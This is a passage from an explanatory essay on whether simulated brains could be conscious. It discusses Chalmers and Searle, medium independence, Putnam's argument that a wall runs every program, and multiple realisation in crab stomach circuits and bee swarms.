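Chalmers rejects the supposition because he thinks it absurd that someone's experience could change so dramatically without their being able to notice. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that Chalmers built that result into the argument. If the replacement parts must leave all behaviour unchanged, nobody can report a change, whether or not one has happened. Harnad compares feeling to heat. A simulated furnace can't warm a real house, and he argues that we would judge simulated feeling the same way if feeling were as easy for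 others to detect as heat.

Harnad seems right that the argument is not a proof, but it does commit Searle's side to accepting that people could be badly wrong about their own present experience and have no way of finding out. Some philosophers find this easier to accept than the idea that a set of water pipes could be conscious.

The argument must also extend from a brain made of chips to a program on an ordinary computer. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny demons, then having one demon take over its neighbours' work until it does everything. Supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure in a physical system, reject this step. They think chips wired like neurons might be conscious, but a simulation of the same brain on an ordinary computer would not be, because the computer's circuits are wired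 quite differently from the brain.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only simulations that preserve the brain's organisation in enough detail to determine its behaviour. He thinks this probably means the level of neurons or something a little coarser. The diffusion model uses one running total in place of a great many neurons, so running it does not create a mind.

### Describing a system by computation and explaining it as a computer

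Chalmers accepts that a stomach, like everything else, carries out some computation. But a desktop computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the stomach's process digestion.

In 2007, Piccinini drew a related distinction between using computation to model a system, as astronomers do with Mars, and explaining what a system does by the computations it performs, as engineers do with calculators.

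On Piccinini's account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process something according to a rule that depends only on certain differences and ignores the rest of the physical detail. A calculator's circuits respond to the difference between two voltage levels, and the circuits' colour and weight don't matter. A system using cogs or water could follow the same rule, so Piccinini calls such processes "medium-independent". Digestion depends on the chemistry of food, so it isn't a computation.

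Medium independence explains the three cases at the start well. A simulated calculator adds because adding is medium-independent, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest because digestion isn't. Applying the test to the mind requires finding out whether the brain's processes are medium-independent too, which Piccinini thinks is a question for neuroscience.

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, doubts that medium independence is a good test of whether a system computes. A rotating lawn sprinkler turns water pressure into a regular pattern of jets according to a rule, but nobody calls it a computer. A loose definition of "medium-independent" would let too many systems like this pass. Under a strict definition, neurons may fail because they depend on particular voltages and chemicals, unless we have already assumed that those details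 don't matter. Maley would bring representation back into the definition of computation, so that a system computes only if its states stand for something.

### Does a wall run every program?

Chalmers's position would be hard to defend if every object ran every program. In 1988 Putnam, who had turned against the computational theory of mind, argued that ordinary objects go through the steps of any simple computation. An object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its successive states to match the computation, as with the warming rock that "computed" 0, 1, 0, 1. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the program's structure. On his argument, a big enough wall would also run any program that a brain runs, so it would have a mind if running the right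 program were enough for one.

Chalmers answers with two conditions. First, it must be true that the object would follow every instruction in the program, even those for situations that never arise. The warming rock failed this condition. Second, if the program has separate parts, such as the cells of a tape, each must correspond to a separate part of the object.

These conditions are very hard to meet. Six on/off switches have 64 combined states, so a program for them needs 64 instructions, each giving the state that follows one of the 64. If an object with 64 states changes arbitrarily, the chance that it matches every instruction is 1 in 64⁶⁴, or about 1 in 10¹¹⁶. Relabelling the states doesn't help much, since there are only about 10⁸⁹ ways to do it. A program that matched a brain would have vastly more than 64 states.

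Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against the first condition. Suppose that a robot feels something while its program runs for an hour. Before a second, identical hour, an engineer deletes the instructions that the robot isn't going to use. Everything that happens inside the robot is the same as before, so it would be strange if deleting those instructions ended its feelings. But the robot now only goes through a fixed sequence of states, and the states of a rock can be matched to such a sequence.

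This is a good reason to doubt that experience depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. But it doesn't imply that rocks are conscious, because Chalmers's second condition still applies. The robot has parts that affect one another, while Putnam's method labels each state of the rock as a whole.

Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation would probably rule out the claim that a wall is running WordStar. His deeper objection was that nothing is a computation in itself. A rock shaped like a chair serves as a chair only for someone who uses it as one, and he thought the same was true of computers. Yet he accepted that scientists might discover a pattern of events in a brain that matched a program. Chalmers's argument requires only such a pattern, so he and Searle disagree mainly about whether the pattern is enough for a mind.

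An object can also have several such patterns at once. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, notes that very simple devices can perform quite different computations at the same time, even under strict conditions. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage.

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both low | Low |
| Both high | High |
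| Any other combination | Medium |

If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". If we count low as 0 and medium and high as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". Both descriptions are true of the device and differ only in how they group the voltages.

Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, because one brain-like object might carry out two computations that belong to two different minds. Chalmers accepts that one object could have two minds. He thinks that if the person in the Chinese room memorised a detailed enough simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain, there would be two minds in one head, and neither would share the other's experiences.

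### Can very different creatures be in the same mental state?

Putnam's argument that pain isn't one kind of brain state applies to other mental states too. If people and octopuses can both be hungry, and hunger has a different physical basis in each, then hunger isn't one kind of brain state either. One such counterexample would refute the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state.

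The octopus is a good candidate for a mind built differently from ours. Its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. Putnam concluded that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states. He compared mental states with the states in a Turing machine's table.

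The argument doesn't fully support that comparison, since mousetraps are multiply realisable too. *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2003) separates the claim that the mind is the brain's functional organisation from the stronger claim that this organisation is a program. The difference affects whether a simulation could have a mind. An artificial heart pumps blood, but a simulated heart doesn't. If minds are like hearts, a robot could have a mind, but a program that only simulated a brain could not.

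Putnam's critics question how common multiple realisation is. In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accused its supporters of a double standard. The supporters compare mental states very loosely when they say that a person and an octopus are both "hungry", since the two look for different food in different ways and may feel quite different. They then compare brain states in fine detail and find that no two match. If they compared brains as loosely as they compare hunger, the brains might match too. Neuroscientists make such loose comparisons when they identify the same brain areas in people and monkeys, and this teaches them a lot about human vision.

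Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test in a 2016 book for whether two systems do the same job in different ways. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour don't count as two ways of pulling a cork, and neither do a steel one and an aluminium one of the same design. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings may count, because they use different mechanisms. Polger and Shapiro therefore require the physical differences to be part of what makes both systems do the same job, and to be more than the ordinary variation within one kind.

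Many well-known examples fail this test. In newborn ferrets, neuroscientists redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals learned to see with it. The redirected signals changed the tissue, so that its cells came to respond to the angles of lines much as cells in normal visual areas do. The experiment is therefore a poor example of vision in a different kind of brain tissue. Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realisation does happen, but less often than philosophers had assumed.

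### A crab's stomach and a swarm of bees

Some of the best evidence comes from the nerves that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Groups of these neurons fire in a fixed order, about once a second, to move food through the last part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven connections. They tried 20,250,000 versions of it, pairing each of 150 combinations of neurons with each of 135,000 combinations of connection strengths.

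About 4 million of the model circuits produced a rhythm with the right general form. In about 450,000, or 2.2% of all the circuits, the timing also fell within the range measured in real lobsters. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms although their neurons and connections differed greatly. A stronger connection elsewhere, or a neuron with different properties, could make up for a weaker connection.

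These differences pass the first part of Polger and Shapiro's test, because they help explain why the rhythms are alike. It is less clear that they pass the second, because every circuit has the same three types of neuron, connected in the same way, and a critic could call the remaining differences ordinary variation. The study also simulated a stomach rhythm rather than a thought. But it does show that researchers can't work out a circuit's exact settings from its normal rhythm, however precisely they measure it.

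The second case involves much larger physical differences. In 2009 James Marshall and colleagues compared decisions in primate brains and insect colonies. When a swarm of honeybees needs a new home, scouts inspect sites and recruit other scouts to the ones they like. Support for each site builds up until one site has enough scouts. Similarly, in a common model of the primate brain, two groups of neurons each gather evidence for one of two options until one group's activity reaches a threshold.

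In the brain model, each group's activity *y* grows with its input *I*, leaks away at a rate *k*, and falls at a rate *w* in proportion to the other group's activity. Leaving out the noise, this means

d*y*₁/d*t* = *I*₁ − *ky*₁ − *wy*₂

d*y*₂/d*t* = *I*₂ − *ky*₂ − *wy*₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a single equation for the difference, *x* = *y*₁ − *y*₂:

d*x*/d*t* = *I*₁ − *I*₂ + (*w* − *k*)*x*

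If *w* and *k* are equal, the last term disappears and *x* drifts at a constant rate, as the running total does in the diffusion model. With the right noise and threshold, this is the fastest way to decide at a given level of accuracy.

Marshall and colleagues found that a colony could come close to the same rule if scouts for one site directly won over scouts for the other. It could not realistically do so in a model where scouts first had to give up their site and become undecided. In 2012, Thomas Seeley and others, including Marshall, reported that scouts for one site butt their heads against scouts advertising another and give a short buzz that makes them stop advertising, much as one group of neurons inhibits another.

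Neurons and bees are very different, so a way of deciding shared by brains and swarms is a clear case of multiple realisation. But few people would infer that a swarm choosing between two hollow trees feels conflicted. The shared equation describes how evidence adds up and leaves out nearly everything else about both systems.

### "The same" depends on how coarse the model is

A partial model groups together states that differ only in ways it ignores. It can also group whole systems this way, and the crab circuits show how the answer changes with the grouping.

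| What two circuits must share to count as the same | Circuits in the group |
|---|---|
| Three neurons that fire in the right general pattern | About 4 million |
| Timing within the range measured in lobsters | About 450,000 |
| The same neurons and the same connection strengths | 1 |

All three groupings are correct, and which one to use depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether food will move through the stomach can use the first or second. Someone testing a drug that blocks one type of connection may need the third, because circuits with the same rhythm can respond differently when a connection gets weaker.

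Whether two circuits are equivalent for a purpose also depends on the range of conditions that purpose involves. Marder's laboratory later found that crab nerve rhythms that looked alike at normal temperatures broke down in different ways when the researchers heated the nerves, so two circuits that are equivalent in cool water can differ in a heatwave.

Bechtel and Mundale's complaint is easier to judge in these terms. Multiple realisation is easy to find if we group mental states coarsely and physical states finely, and hard to find if we group both equally coarsely. The claim that two creatures are "in the same mental state" is therefore incomplete until we say which differences we are ignoring.

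This helps with hunger and decision-making, where psychologists can choose the grouping that suits their question, but less with experience. Whether an octopus feels anything when someone injures it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's purposes. If some grouping of physical systems puts all the conscious ones together, we need to discover it rather than choose it. The dispute between Searle and Chalmers is largely about how fine that grouping has to be.

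### Does consciousness depend on living matter?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that a description of what makes something a mind probably has to be detailed enough to distinguish living things from computers. In 2025 he defended a version of biological naturalism, a term that comes from Searle. A program can be moved from one laptop to another, but a brain's activity can't be separated from its physical makeup in the same way. When a neuron fires, it also uses energy, alters its own chemistry and has to repair itself. Seth also thinks that the brain's most basic job is to predict and control the state of the body, such as its temperature and heartbeat, and that feelings grow out of this. A body usually dies if it stops for a few minutes, unlike a program, which can stop for a year and then carry on.

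Seth doesn't claim to have proved this, and he thinks conscious machines would become more plausible if engineers made them more like living things. In an essay published in January 2026, he warned that people are quick to see a mind in anything that uses language. Hardly anyone thinks AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it has much in common with the language models that some people think are conscious.

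Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, which is some evidence for Seth's view, but not much, because these creatures are also all made mostly of water and all come from Earth. A supporter of Chalmers can also ask why metabolism matters. If it matters because of how it affects the brain's signals and keeps the body stable, it is part of the causal organisation, and a detailed enough simulation could include it. Otherwise, biological naturalists need to explain how it matters.

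Seth argues against Chalmers's chips that only something very like a neuron could do everything a neuron does. This is a fair objection to a chip that only passes on spikes. It is weaker against a chip that also calculates how tiredness or a lack of sugar would change those spikes, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as it would from a neuron. The two sides then disagree about whether calculating the effects of a metabolism is as good as having one, which is much like the disagreement about the stomach.

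The philosopher Ned Block argued in 2025 that consciousness might depend on the brain's computations and also on the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Simple animals are better candidates for consciousness than clever machines if the mechanisms matter more, and worse candidates if the computations do. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree that the brain computes, but think that its computing is inseparable from its physical material, because neurons' separate spikes and continuous chemical and electrical changes constantly affect one another.

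In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) disagrees with Seth, holding that consciousness is a functional property that doesn't depend on any particular material. Fitz proposes to test this in an artificial world of cells that follow simple rules, like the Game of Life. Networks in that world would learn to predict what happens near them and send one another messages, and researchers would watch whether the networks develop a shared model of themselves. The experiment could reveal a lot about how self-models arise, but Seth could accept every result and still deny that the networks felt anything.

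The same problem affects any experiment that measures only what a system does. The philosopher Tom McClelland argued in 2025 that we should be agnostic, because everything we know about consciousness comes from living creatures, and we can't tell from it whether being alive is essential. This seems the most reasonable position at present. Researchers can compare conscious and unconscious states in people, but they are all alive, so the comparison can't show which of the two explanations is right.

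### Why a model can be useful whichever side is right

Searle and Chalmers both accept that a computer could simulate the brain. They hold two of Penrose's four positions, but they predict the same behavior from the simulation. The diffusion model's estimates would therefore be equally accurate whichever of them is right, so a psychologist who uses it to find out whether a drug makes people less cautious doesn't need to settle their disagreement.

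It often helps that a simulation is not the real thing. Engineers can flood a simulated town repeatedly to find out where to build a wall, without drowning anyone. Neuroscientists can silence any neuron in the simulated fly and restore it a moment later. If Searle is right, they could also simulate a stroke in a complete model of a human brain without harming anyone.

A few uses of a model do depend on whether running it would produce a mind. Someone who hopes to survive as a digital copy needs the copy to have experiences, not just to predict perfectly what they would have said. Explanation also depends on the answer to some extent. If the brain computes, a program might describe the steps by which it reaches a decision. If it doesn't, the program can still predict the decision, but neuroscientists would have to find the steps some other way.

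The answer would matter most if Chalmers is right and a model becomes very detailed. Doctors might want to test painkillers on a simulated brain before giving them to patients, and a more accurate simulation would be more useful. But if the simulation was accurate because it copied the brain's organisation closely enough, then on Chalmers's view it would also be in pain.
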